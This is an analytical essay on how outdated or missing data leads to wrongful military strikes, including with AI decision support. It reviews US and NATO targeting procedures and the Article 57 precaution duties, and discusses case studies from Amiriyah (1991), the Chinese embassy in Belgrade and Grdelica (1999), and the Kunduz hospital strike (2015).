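# Out-of-date and incomplete data in AI-assisted military targeting

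## How military targets are checked, and how the information ages

Military targeting means choosing what to attack in a war, and with what. Armed forces do much of this using stored material such as written records of sites, satellite photographs, intercepted communications and drone video. In recent years, several have added artificial intelligence (AI) software that sorts this material and recommends targets to the people who decide. If the records or sensor data are out of date, the software can recommend an unlawful or disastrous strike without malfunctioning.

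Suppose an analyst correctly records a building as a barracks. Two years later the soldiers leave and a school moves in, but nobody updates the record. Seven years after the original entry, a war breaks out, and a program searching for military housing in the district returns the building with exact coordinates and a recommendation to strike. The location is correct, but the recommendation is based on a record that has been wrong for five years.

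Data currency is how well a piece of information still matches the world when somebody uses it. It differs from accuracy in the ordinary sense because information can go out of date even when the analyst made no mistake. Slow change happens over months or years as a place becomes something else, as with the school. Late change happens in the minutes or hours before impact, as when a family walks into a house that really does hold an enemy command post.

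### From database entry to impact

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes American targeting as a cycle of six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of weapons, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment of the results. The barracks enters the cycle long before any war, because each regional command keeps a database of possible targets in its area. Every facility in the national intelligence database has an identification number, coordinates and a category code for its function. The barracks has a military code, whereas codes beginning with 496 stand for civilian schools.

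When planners propose a building as a target, they open an electronic folder on it and add images, a description and a statement of what it does for the enemy. Once the folder meets an intermediate standard, the building goes on a list of candidates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets a five-year interval for rechecking the folder's images and diagrams in ordinary planning. In a crisis, they should be rechecked "as quickly as possible before operations commence". A reviewer who finds an image still valid adds a "revalidated" date and leaves the original production date in place, so a careful reader can see how old the material is. It is harder to tell what the reviewer checked. A command that hands advanced work on a target to another organisation must state that each facility is "still present/has been verified", but a barracks that has become a school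 could still be described as present.

Target vetting reviews whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, so it seems the natural stage at which to notice the school, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff make it optional. The commander requests it when there is a high risk that analysts have misidentified a site's function, or when a site may serve both soldiers and civilians. The Joint Chiefs argue that vetting every target would strain the intelligence agencies and take effort away from the riskier targets. That is a fair argument about scarce analysts, but it relies on somebody knowing in advance which records are doubtful, and an out-of-date record of a barracks looks just like an accurate one.

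The next step is validation, in which a board asks whether the target serves the commander's objectives and whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Military lawyers advise the board. If the folder describes the building as a barracks, the lawyers can reason correctly from that description and conclude that the target is lawful. The board then places the building on the joint target list.

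A separate no-strike list names protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack without special authority. Some places are listed for reasons of policy, and Germany recorded a reservation in NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), that attacking a listed place does not always break the law. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) requires staff to compare the target lists with the no-strike list whenever either changes, and to check each target against the latest no-strike list before an attack. Staff must also record a school inside a military base as a separate facility and presume that it is a working school until someone confirms otherwise.

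A no-strike list is less of an independent safeguard than it looks, because staff begin it by searching the national database for protected category codes. A school still coded as a barracks does not come up in that search, so the no-strike list repeats the database's error. The other ways onto the list depend on someone reporting the site. Aid organisations, allies and diplomats can do this, even by telephone, and a command may add an unverified place at once if it seems to be in danger.

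Next, analysts prepare a collateral damage estimate, which is the harm a strike would probably cause to civilians and civilian property. They draw a hazard radius around the aimpoint and look for protected objects inside it. If they find any, they repeat the analysis in more detail with a different weapon or fuze setting. There can be as many as five levels of analysis, and the last estimates casualties. The images used should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if a commander grants a waiver and intelligence shows no sign of change. The Joint Chiefs of Staff specify in a footnote that this limit does not imply a matching standard for updating databases, so a target folder can contain a three-month-old photograph and a seven-year-old description. The estimate also deals much more with a target's surroundings than with its identity, which other people are primarily responsible for establishing.

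The same instruction calls these estimates "perishable" and excludes unknown transient civilians from them. These are people passing through or briefly near a target, such as drivers and pedestrians. The instruction advises analysts to study the pattern of life around a site, which helps them anticipate regular events such as a weekly market but is much less useful for predicting occasional visits.

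The commander then approves, changes or rejects a prioritised list of targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the intelligence agencies should have another chance to object at this point, "especially if considerable time has passed since the target was validated". Units receive their orders and plan the mission, and while it is being carried out, staff confirm the target again, change it or cancel it. The last look is the final observation of a target while the weapon can still be stopped or diverted. An abort cancels a strike after approval or diverts a weapon already in the air.

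### A target found minutes earlier

If a drone crew sees a rocket launcher pull into a yard, and the launcher is not on any target list, staff handle it through what American doctrine calls dynamic targeting. They usually do this within the current 24-hour period, in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standard of diligence as for a planned strike, but accept that such a target may reach the execution stage with a less detailed description. The target must still be checked against the no-strike list.

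The two routes have nearly opposite weaknesses. The crew can see the launcher, so it hardly matters what stood in the yard seven years ago. But nobody has studied the house next door, and a family that went indoors before the drone arrived does not appear on the video. The planned strike on the barracks draws on a thick folder but possibly no recent observation. In a reservation to NATO's doctrine, Italy maintains that only dynamic targeting always requires positive identification during the mission phase. On that reading, forces can strike a fixed building based on an identification made during planning.

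Some targets fall in between. For example, planners might prepare an attack on a mobile missile unit months ahead and carry it out when the unit appears. The strike then depends on both an old target folder and a new sighting.

### Software that recommends and weapons that select

A decision support system is software that gathers and analyses data and recommends targets or actions, leaving the decision to a person. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that uses a fixed formula to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, and many perform data fusion, which combines several sources into one picture or estimate. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform made by Palantir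 that the US military uses to combine intelligence and plan strikes.

Unlike decision support software, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, place such weapons only in the execution phase, while decision support can be used at any point from planning to damage assessment. They add that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same error in decision support software leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The distinction is not always sharp. The American Patriot air defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system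 fires by itself.

How well human review protects against an old record depends on what other information the reviewer can see. An officer who opens the folder to check the program's recommendation finds the same category code that produced it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, makes the officer less likely to look for other evidence. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a study of these systems that it had commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, along with its own observations. In those observations, the ICRC warns of people who merely "rubber stamp" an output. Commanders have a legal duty to assess information from all available sources, and the ICRC thinks that relying on one system's output to judge whether an object is a military objective "at any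 given time" is unlikely to satisfy that duty. It proposes, among other things, designing systems so that users can cross-check an output against a different source.

The ICRC also reports the opposing argument that software can review more material, faster, and so may find a photograph showing a playground that a tired analyst would have missed. This depends on whether the system has access to the photograph and how it weighs a new image against an old entry.

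Speed also has mixed effects. According to some estimates that Holland Michel collected, a search for targets that used to take hours could take minutes. If a strike follows promptly, a shorter process leaves less time for civilians to arrive unnoticed. But it doesn't make the target's record any more current, and it leaves staff less time to question whether the record is out of date.

### Four kinds of error

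Civilian deaths in a strike are not always the result of an error. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (IHL is international humanitarian law, the law of war) distinguishes cases in which a commander foresees some civilian harm and judges it not excessive from cases in which the attackers mistook the target or did not know that civilians were within the weapon's reach. The information behind such a mistake can have failed in four ways.

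It can be old, like the barracks entry.

Data can be missing because nobody ever collected it. Data on transient civilians is the most common example, but data on whole towns can be missing too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have analysts who lack a target list to guide them look for protected sites in the national capital first, then in regional capitals, then in other cities by population. Places with fewer than 20,000 people come last.

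Someone may also know a fact that never reaches the people planning the strike. An analyst in another office may have noticed the playground but have no power to alter the entry. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's standards, only accounts with the right producer code can create, update or delete the controlled records; other users must submit a change request. This keeps careless edits out of the database but delays corrections. The standards also assume that routine intelligence production may be suspended or delayed in a crisis, when a pending correction matters most. "Incomplete input" commonly refers to a fact that matters to the decision but never reaches the system or its users, either because nobody collected it or because somebody did and failed to pass it on.

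Finally, people or software can misread information that is current and available to them. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, imagines a factory that lawyers have carefully and correctly found to be a military objective. The attackers fly very high for safety and bomb a similar-looking civilian factory instead. Better records would not have prevented this mistake. Misreading is a problem of perception and training, and it falls outside the subject here, which is information that was old, never collected, or held by someone else and not passed on.

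A real strike can involve more than one of these problems. If the school in the barracks has a website that no targeting analyst has opened, the target entry is out of date, and the information that would correct it exists but has not been passed on.

### The arithmetic of ageing

A simple model shows how quickly such errors build up. Its rates are illustrative; no survey of real sites lies behind them. Suppose that every site has the same small chance of changing its use in any short period, at a rate of λ per year. The chance that a site has stayed the same for t years is then e^(−λt), and the chance that it has changed is

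P(changed) = 1 − e^(−λt)

If sites change at a rate of 1% a year, a seven-year-old record has a 6.8% chance of being wrong (1 − e^(−0.07)). A list of 50 such records contains about 3.4 changed sites on average, and the chance that all 50 are still right is only 3%. A program that draws up 1,000 targets from records of the same age will include about 68 changed sites. The error rate is the same for the longer list, but the number of analysts who could vet it has not grown in proportion.

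Recent checks make this kind of change much less likely to go unrecorded. If someone has checked the use of every site within the past 90 days, the chance of a change falls to about 0.25% per record, and a list of 50 contains about 0.12 changed sites on average, compared with 2.4 at the end of a five-year interval. The check has to establish what the building is used for, not just that it still stands.

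The same formula applies to late changes, with time measured in hours. Suppose that civilians arrive at a target twice an hour on average.

| Time from last look to impact | Chance that civilians have arrived |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1.7% |
| 5 minutes | 15% |
| 15 minutes | 39% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1 day | almost 100% |

A database entry is in effect a very early look at the target. Cutting its age from seven years to one day greatly reduces the risk from slow change but makes no practical difference here, because the chance that someone has arrived since the entry is close to 100% either way. Only a later look helps, and only if the attacker can still abort when it finds someone. If a missile flies for an hour and nobody can divert it, the last useful look comes before launch, and a better database does not change the 86%.

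A check shortly before a strike does not reliably reveal slow changes, such as the conversion of a barracks into a school. Thirty seconds of video may show children in the yard, but at night or on a public holiday it shows only a building that still looks like a barracks.

The model assumes constant rates, but real rates vary. Pupils arrive together at eight in the morning and nobody arrives at midnight, so an average of two arrivals an hour would understate the danger in the morning and overstate it at night. War also speeds up changes that are usually slow, as armies leave known bases and displaced families move into empty buildings. The model also ignores departures and treats every change in a building's use as important, although a barracks that becomes an ammunition store may still be a lawful target.

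The calculation also assumes that sites change independently of one another. If a government closes a dozen barracks in one province and gives them all to its education ministry, a dozen records become wrong at once. The average over many lists is still 3.4 errors in 50, but the errors are clustered, so many lists will have fewer and a list for that province may have a dozen.

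## The duty to verify and call off attacks, and the failures of the 1990s

The law of war deals with slow and late change mainly through two duties in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must check what a target is before they strike it, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. In the 1990s, well before AI was used in targeting, American and NATO aircraft killed civilians in three strikes where the attackers lacked one particular fact, and official accounts show fairly exactly what it was each time.

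### What Article 57 requires

Queguiner, writing in the Red Cross's law review, uses Article 57 as a primary source for the precautions an attacker must take. The article begins with a general duty of "constant care" to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are neither civilians nor civilian objects. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm, and must not launch an attack if they can expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. They must also warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. These duties apply regardless of how the target was found, so a target proposed by software needs the same verification as one proposed by an analyst.

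A separate clause requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Unlike the verification clause, which applies to planners and decision-makers, this clause does not specify who must act. Lawyers generally read it as covering anyone able to stop the attack, including a pilot or the person steering a bomb.

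If a pilot sees that a barracks has become a school, the pilot must call off the attack, however valuable the building seemed in the plan. But if a family walks into a house that does hold a command post, the attacker must weigh their likely deaths against the value of the command post, and may lawfully go ahead if the harm would not be excessive.

How much checking the law requires depends on what "feasible" means. When Algeria joined the treaty, it declared that feasible precautions are those possible given the circumstances, information and means available at the time (text from WIPO's legal database). The US State Department prefers "practicable" and takes both military and humanitarian considerations into account. Under either wording, a commander with a drone overhead and two days to spare must check more than one who is under fire and has neither. Nobody should judge either commander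 by facts that emerged only later.

The phrase about available information leaves unclear whom the information must be available to. If only the contents of the target folder count, a state could reduce its duty by neglecting its databases. In 2000, a committee at the ICTY, the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, set out a standard that closes most of this loophole. A commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about potential targets, and must direct forces to use the technical means they have to identify targets properly during operations. The committee called the obligation "high but not absolute". The ICRC's commentary on Article 57 is stricter about doubt. Its rule applies only once someone has a doubt, but even a slight one obliges planners to ask for more information and, if necessary, to order more reconnaissance.

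The duty to cancel has a similar weakness. It begins only when a problem "becomes apparent", so an attacker who has stopped watching the target may never come under it. Article 57 does not expressly require anyone to watch a target until impact. A similar requirement could be derived from the duty of constant care, and the ICTY committee's remark about identifying targets during operations supports that reading, but it would still be limited to what is feasible. If a missile has no camera and takes no new instructions, there may be nothing feasible to do after launch. An attacker who uses such missiles will therefore have fewer occasions to break the rule than one who keeps a camera on the target, which is an odd result for a rule meant to protect civilians.

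The protocol came into force on 7 December 1978, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 states as having ratified it by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. These states are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally practise and accept as law. The ICRC notes that rules on the conduct of hostilities exist in custom alongside the protocol, and that they cover civil wars as well as wars between states. Human Rights Watch, which investigated the 1991 bombing of Iraq, adds that the United States has recognised most of the relevant provisions as custom. Since Iran, Israel and the United States are all outside the treaty, any legal finding on the strike that hit a school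 in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, including the UN mission's, has to rest largely on custom.

Article 52(3) of the protocol requires an attacker, in case of doubt, to presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. The US Department of Defense's 1992 *Report to Congress on the Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* denies that this presumption is customary law. The department argued that the presumption shifts the burden of proof from the defender, who knows what the building is for, to the attacker, who does not, and that it demands a certainty seldom found in combat. The department used the case of Amiriyah to make this argument.

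### Amiriyah, 1991

At about 4.30 am on 13 February 1991, during the Gulf War, American F-117 aircraft dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on a concrete shelter in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad. The first reportedly hit an air vent, and the second went through the roof and exploded inside. Iraq reported 204 deaths to a UN committee, while the director of Baghdad's forensic institute counted 310, about 130 of them children. According to Human Rights Watch's *The Means and Methods of Attack*, no other allied attack in that air war had a higher reported toll.

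American planners knew that Iraq had built the structure as a civilian air-raid shelter in the mid-1980s, but they believed it had since become a military command post. On the day of the attack, American officers cited intercepted communications, soldiers regularly present at the site, barbed wire around the building and a camouflaged roof, and said that the activity had appeared only in the previous two or three weeks. The US Department of Defense later added that Iraq had posted armed guards there. On this account, the planners did not know that civilians were spending the night on a level above the command centre.

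It is disputed whether the building contained a command centre. By the time Human Rights Watch wrote, the Pentagon had released none of its intercepts or photographs. A European journalist who climbed onto the roof soon after the attack reported no camouflage paint or barbed wire, and signs marked the building as a public shelter. Iraqi testimony is inconclusive. A hospital director said that the shelter had been reserved for important people until about two weeks before the bombing, when the authorities let local residents in. A resident repeated a friend's claim that there had been communications equipment in the building until a couple of days before the bombing. Ten years later, RFE/RL broadcast another former resident's account, which supported the American version. The friend's claim is hearsay, but if it is true, American intelligence about the building was correct in January and out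 of date on the night of the attack.

The Department of Defense argued that the attack was lawful because commanders had evidence of military use and no knowledge of civilians, and the law judges them on the information reasonably available at the time. It said they might have waited for the civilians to leave if they had known about them, though in its view the law did not require them to wait. It blamed Iraq for putting civilians and a military headquarters in the same building.

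Human Rights Watch answered that the building's history should have raised a doubt. The US Air Force's own manual on the law of war listed prior use among the important factors in deciding whether an object is military. Under Article 65 of the protocol, a civil defence shelter also loses its protection only after a warning has been ignored, and nobody gave one. The Article 65 argument is legally weaker, because the United States was not a party to the protocol and, as Human Rights Watch acknowledged, had never said whether it regarded the article as customary law.

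The factual objection is harder to answer. Lieutenant General Thomas Kelly of the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the civilians might have gone in after dark, when the United States was not conducting reconnaissance. Human Rights Watch asked why nobody had seen them leave in the morning. Fawzi Muhtasseb, whose wife and five children died in the shelter, told its researchers that his family had been sleeping there since the second or third day of the bombing. They went in at about five in the afternoon and came home at about seven in the morning, and in mid-February the sun is up in Baghdad at both times.

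A more recent database entry would probably not have saved these people. The Americans had recently reclassified the building from shelter to command post, and that update removed its protection. It might have helped if the new entry had prominently noted the old use as a reason to check. In the minutes before the bombs fell, the building was closed and everybody inside was asleep, so a last look would have given no reason to abort. The useful time to look was the previous afternoon or any morning of the preceding weeks. A public warning might have worked without better intelligence, because the civilians only needed to know that the Americans now considered the building a target.

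### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

From March to June 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo. Shortly before midnight on 7 May, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided 2,000-pound bombs on what its crew took to be the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that bought equipment for the Yugoslav military. The building was the Chinese embassy, and three Chinese journalists died. Pickering, the American diplomat who delivered the official explanation to the Chinese government, put the number of injured at 20 in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999). The ICTY committee later estimated 15.

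The first error came from the method used to locate the building and had little to do with old data. An intelligence officer had the directorate's correct street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but needed coordinates. None of the three available maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997, showed the directorate. The officer marked two hotels and a party headquarters with known addresses about a mile to the east, and drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti. This gives a rough position if parallel streets share the same numbering, but the streets in this part of Belgrade did not. The lines led to a building about 300 metres from the right one. Soldiers learn the technique for finding distant points in the field, but Pickering called it totally inappropriate for precision targeting.

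The second error was a clear example of slow change. China had moved its embassy to New Belgrade in 1996, but every American database that listed it still gave the old site, about four miles away, so staff found no protected places when they checked around the supposed directorate. Many people knew the new address. American diplomats had been to the building, and it was in the telephone book. A 1997 intelligence report also gave the correct address, but nobody entered it in a database because it was incidental to the report's subject.

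Several layers of review then failed to catch the error because they all drew on the same information. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), Director George Tenet's testimony to Congress, three agency meetings considered the proposed target, but nobody discussed how the officer had located it. The target package carried no caution about the location, so military reviewers assumed it was right. They compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those that mapping analysts had put in the database, a check that Pickering called circular. The "no-hit" list also repeated the old address because its compilers had not built it independently.

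Tenet explained why the entry was old. The databases existed "to catalog targets not non-targets", and embassies got little attention because nobody planned to attack them. Maintenance was often the first activity cut when resources were tight. Tenet also thought it impossible to keep databases current for cities around the world. If he was right, an army cannot rely on updates alone and needs some way to find out which entries matter before a particular strike. One way would have been to ask the people who had worked in Belgrade, but nobody did.

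There was also a chance to stop the attack. An intelligence officer who came across the proposal by accident remembered seeing, some years earlier, that the directorate was a block away from the chosen building. On 4 May, three days before the strike, the officer telephoned the task force in Naples to say so, and that evening found information that tended to confirm it. But the officer, unaware that the directorate was already on the strike list, left for two days of training without managing to pass the information on. The officer returned on the afternoon of 7 May, learned that the attack was due that night, failed to reach the original contact, and raised the matter with someone else in Naples, but the bomber was already on its way. Staff in Europe later recalled understanding that the building was a legitimate target belonging to the directorate, even if it was not the headquarters.

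A current database would very probably have prevented the bombing, as both CIA and State Department accounts conclude, but only because the wrong building happened to be an embassy. If the lines on the map had led to an ordinary office block, even a perfect no-strike list would not have caught the 300-metre error. A last look would not have helped either, because satellite images showed no flags or seals and the crew could not have made out a flag at night from their height. The inquiry did not blame any technical obstacle for the failure to call off the attack. Tenet thought that senior managers might have been able to intervene in time, but the officer's doubt never reached them. There was no agreed way for someone without authority over a target to put it on hold.

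Afterwards, the United States required all its agencies to report when a foreign embassy moves, and set up faster procedures for urgent database updates. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, deputy defence secretary Hamre (1999) proposed that target folders describe how analysts had located the target. He believed senior officers would have questioned the location if they had known the method.

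### The train at Grdelica, 1999

On 12 April 1999, at about 11.40 am, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in eastern Serbia. NATO regarded the bridge as part of a supply route to Serbian forces in Kosovo, and there is no suggestion that it had the wrong bridge or an old record. A five-carriage passenger train travelling south from Belgrade came onto the bridge while the first guided bomb was in flight. The bomb cut one carriage in half. The aircraft came round again and released a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and that bomb also hit parts of the train. At least ten people died and at least 15 were injured.

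In the first strike, the missing information was a train's position over a few seconds. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, showed the cockpit video at a press conference and said the pilot had seen a flash of movement less than a second before impact, too late to steer the bomb away. A German researcher, Ekkehard Wenz, studied the footage and concluded that NATO's video made events look faster than they were and that there had been considerably more time. The ICTY committee thought that even on Wenz's figures, the person controlling the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds.

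At an assumed 80 kilometres an hour, the train would have covered about 22 metres a second. It would have been about 150 metres away seven seconds before impact, and more than a kilometre away a minute before. Clark described the pilot as staring at the aim point on a five-inch screen that showed only a small part of the scene. Looking more widely would therefore have helped more than looking later, for instance with a second observer watching the line in both directions before release. A timetable might also have revealed the train, but no improvement to a database of buildings would have.

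The time of day also affected the risk to civilians, and Human Rights Watch had criticised daytime attacks on Iraqi bridges in 1991 for this reason. In Nasiriyya, a bomb hit a bridge at three in the afternoon while people were walking home across it, and a local doctor reported 100 deaths among the casualties brought to his hospital. A train could still be on a bridge at night, but it is less likely, and planners can choose the hour of an attack days ahead.

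The second bomb differs from the first because the crew knew about the train by then. According to Clark, the pilot believed that he still had to complete his mission and aimed at the end of the bridge away from where the train had come. Smoke and cloud then hid the bridge, and the train had slid forward. In the pilot's favour, the bridge was still standing and still a military objective, and the law allows some civilian harm in attacking one. But Wenz estimated that the bridge was only about 50 metres long, so aiming at the far end gave little protection to anyone on board the wrecked passenger train. Nothing in the account suggests that the bridge had to be destroyed within minutes. The necessary abort required no technology, since the crew had only to keep the second bomb on the aircraft until they could see.

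### How the tribunal's committee judged NATO

The tribunal's prosecutor set up the committee on 14 May 1999, during the bombing, in response to requests to investigate NATO's leaders. The committee had to advise whether there were sufficient grounds for a criminal investigation. In its final report in 2000, it recommended against investigating either the campaign as a whole or any single incident. Carla Del Ponte, by then the prosecutor, told the UN Security Council on 2 June 2000 that she accepted the recommendation (Amnesty International, 2000).

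The committee was judging possible crimes, which are harder to establish than a breach of Article 57. It held that the crime of unlawful attack requires intention or recklessness, not just simple negligence. A state can therefore breach its duty to verify through carelessness without any individual having committed an offence that the tribunal could try, so a decision not to investigate does not mean the precautions were adequate.

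The ICTY committee found that the embassy was clearly a civilian building. It assigned no responsibility to the crew, who had been given the wrong target, and thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when officials of another agency had given them wrong information. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's own standard that a commander must have an effective system for collecting and evaluating information. Under that standard, the inquiry should start with how bad information came through the system. The committee described the inadequate databases as the "critical linchpin" of the failure, but when it considered responsibility, it did not ask whether relying on them met the standard.

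Another part of the standard may explain why. The committee held that precautions should not necessarily be judged on one incident, and that a small number of failures does not necessarily make them inadequate if they have worked in a very high percentage of cases. NATO did well on this test. Hamre testified that the embassy was the only one of more than 900 targets that planners had located in the wrong building, and that the system had worked for 99.9% of them. This approach makes sense because no system of checks is perfect, and a single disaster is little evidence of how well a system usually works.

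But an average over all targets can hide a part of the system that does not work. The directorate was the only target the CIA picked in the whole campaign, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported from the same hearing, so this route onto the target list failed the only time it was used. According to Pickering, the method of drawing parallel lines was also used only for this target.

In the train case, the committee's members agreed that there was too little information to justify investigating the first bomb. They disagreed about whether the crew had shown an element of recklessness in releasing the second, but all advised against an investigation. The committee's criteria allowed the prosecutor to consider the chances of obtaining enough evidence for a conviction. But recklessness was one of the two states of mind that would have made the attack a crime, and an investigation was the ordinary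 way to settle the disagreement.

The committee considered it important that crews stopped an attack near Djakovica in Kosovo on 14 April 1999 as soon as they became aware of civilians. Pilots at 15,000 feet had mistaken vehicles, including tractors carrying refugees, for a military convoy, and the bombing killed about 70 to 75 people. The committee's own chronology is a little less favourable, since someone voiced doubt about the convoy at about 12.40 and the order to suspend came at about 13.00. The duty to cancel was still carried out, though late, because people were watching the road and could pass doubts upwards. The committee did not explain why the second bomb at Grdelica, which the crew released after they knew of the train, deserved the same outcome.

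Critics also objected to how the committee had worked. It relied on documents, most of them public, and did not visit Yugoslavia or interview those who directed or flew the campaign. It tended to assume that NATO's press statements were honest and reliable, although NATO had answered its specific questions only in general terms. Amnesty International complained that the report did not explain what difficulties the committee expected in gathering evidence, according to WSWS (2000), a socialist news site opposed to the war. IWPR reported Del Ponte's reply that the tribunal had far more experienced experts, that Amnesty might not have had all of the committee's information, and that a prosecutor needs evidence that will prove a case in court beyond reasonable doubt. Her last point is a fair standard for bringing charges but a less convincing reason not to look for evidence. The committee's own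 description of its sources as mostly public weakens her suggestion that Amnesty might have lacked information.

The report's legal weight is uncertain. Schwabach notes in *NATO's War in Kosovo and the Final Report to the Prosecutor* that the prosecutor's office does not make rules, though its actions may indicate where the law is going. All the consequences for the embassy bombing came from the American government. The CIA dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six senior managers, and the United States agreed to pay $28 million to China and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead.

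## Strikes guided by live video, 2001 to 2022

The pilot at Grdelica had a few seconds to look at a five-inch screen, but from 2001 the United States flew armed drones over Afghanistan that could circle above one street for hours and send live video to distant crews, analysts and commanders. If somebody could watch a building on the day of a strike, an old database entry would matter less, and people who arrived shortly before the strike would appear on the screen. The New York Times later described the promise as "extraordinary technology" that would let the American military kill the right people and spare the others. President Barack Obama called the bombing of Islamic State "the most precise air campaign in history".

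Some of this hope was justified. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road that troops often used, and suspected them of burying a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they flew round to another angle and saw that the two were children. The camera helped because the crew had time and were willing to doubt their first impression.

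### What a live picture leaves out

A camera can show a wide area or a small area in detail, but not both at once. If a drone's picture is 1,280 pixels wide and covers a 640-metre width of ground, each pixel is half a metre across and a child is a smudge. If the operator zooms in until the picture is 64 metres wide, each pixel covers five centimetres, but the picture shows only a hundredth of the ground it did before. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour takes about 23 seconds to get from the edge of the wide picture to the middle, but only a little over two seconds in the narrow one, which is too little warning to be useful when a missile has already been in flight for 20 seconds.

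Lewis and Ilachinski work at CNA, an American research organisation that has long studied civilian casualties for the US military. They found that drone operators often zoom in just before an attack, and that a leading cause of civilian harm in recent American operations was people or vehicles moving into the area unnoticed. By the time the operator saw them, it was too late to abort or steer the weapon away. Forces in Afghanistan had earlier found a simple remedy, which was to switch to a wider view before deciding to fire.

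Ordinary cameras cannot see through roofs. Lewis and Ilachinski cite confirmed cases of families hiding in buildings amid heavy fighting, where military forces had assumed that everyone had fled. An empty street is weak evidence that the houses are empty, and during a battle it may even suggest that people are sheltering inside. The view from overhead also makes it hard to judge height, which is the easiest way to tell a child from an adult. Infrared cameras, which crews rely on at night, show heat, not colour, so a red cross on a roof may not stand out.

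A crew's belief about who is in the video can also be out of date, even when the picture is only seconds old. A drone crew may correctly identify a fighter's white car and follow it through traffic, then start following another white car without noticing. Lewis and Ilachinski call this a misassociation, and say it often happens because nobody checks again whether it is still the same vehicle. It can also happen when one crew hands a target over to another that has only a description and a location to go on.

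### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

On 28 September 2015 the Taliban captured Kunduz, a city of 300,000 people in northern Afghanistan. American special forces and Afghan units fought their way back in and held the police chief's compound. In the early hours of 3 October, an American AC-130 gunship, an aircraft that circles its target and fires from its side, fired 211 rounds into a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders (Médecins Sans Frontières, or MSF). U.S. military investigators counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. Doctors Without Borders (2016) put the dead at 42, including 14 of its staff.

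The American military had known about the hospital for years. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), one of the military's intelligence systems identified the building as a hospital in November 2012, and staff added it to the no-strike list on 28 October 2014. When the fighting began, MSF sent its coordinates again through the United Nations, and at least 35 people received them by email. Every record of the hospital was current and correct, whereas the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had been listed at an old address.

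The crew had none of this information. The gunship took off 69 minutes early because troops were in contact with the enemy, so the crew missed their briefing and left without up-to-date maps. An air headquarters emailed the hospital's location to an officer on the aircraft before take-off but never checked that it had arrived. Investigators later found the message on the officer's computer, stamped as received on 4 October, the day after the strike. One of the aircraft's main communications systems failed on the way to Kunduz. The Press Herald reported that General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, said the crew lacked the no-strike list because of the hurried launch, and that aircraft would now have to carry such data pre-loaded. Pre-loaded data would have helped, but the crew still had working radios and could have asked someone to check a position against the list.

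The intended target was a compound belonging to the Afghan intelligence service, which Afghan special forces planned to clear that night. The gunship had moved to avoid a threat from the ground, which made its sensors less accurate, and the coordinates it received led to an empty field. The crew looked for a more likely target and found a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. They asked whether it was the target, and 15 seconds later the controller on the ground told them it was. Neither the controller nor the ground commander could see the compound, and the crew did not know that both were relying on what Afghan colleagues had told them.

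A few minutes later the crew nearly corrected the mistake. The aircraft had moved back over the city, and when a crew member entered the original coordinates again, the camera turned to a different compound, the correct one, which looked to the operator like a county prison. The navigator asked for a better description, and the controller mentioned an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital roughly fitted that description too, and the crew went back to it.

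The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes in all and saw nine people walking about and nothing hostile. When they reported the nine people, the controller replied that they were hostile because the Taliban held the compound. One sensor operator complained that the controller was being "very vague". Another crew member had seen the site on an earlier mission without learning that it was a hospital.

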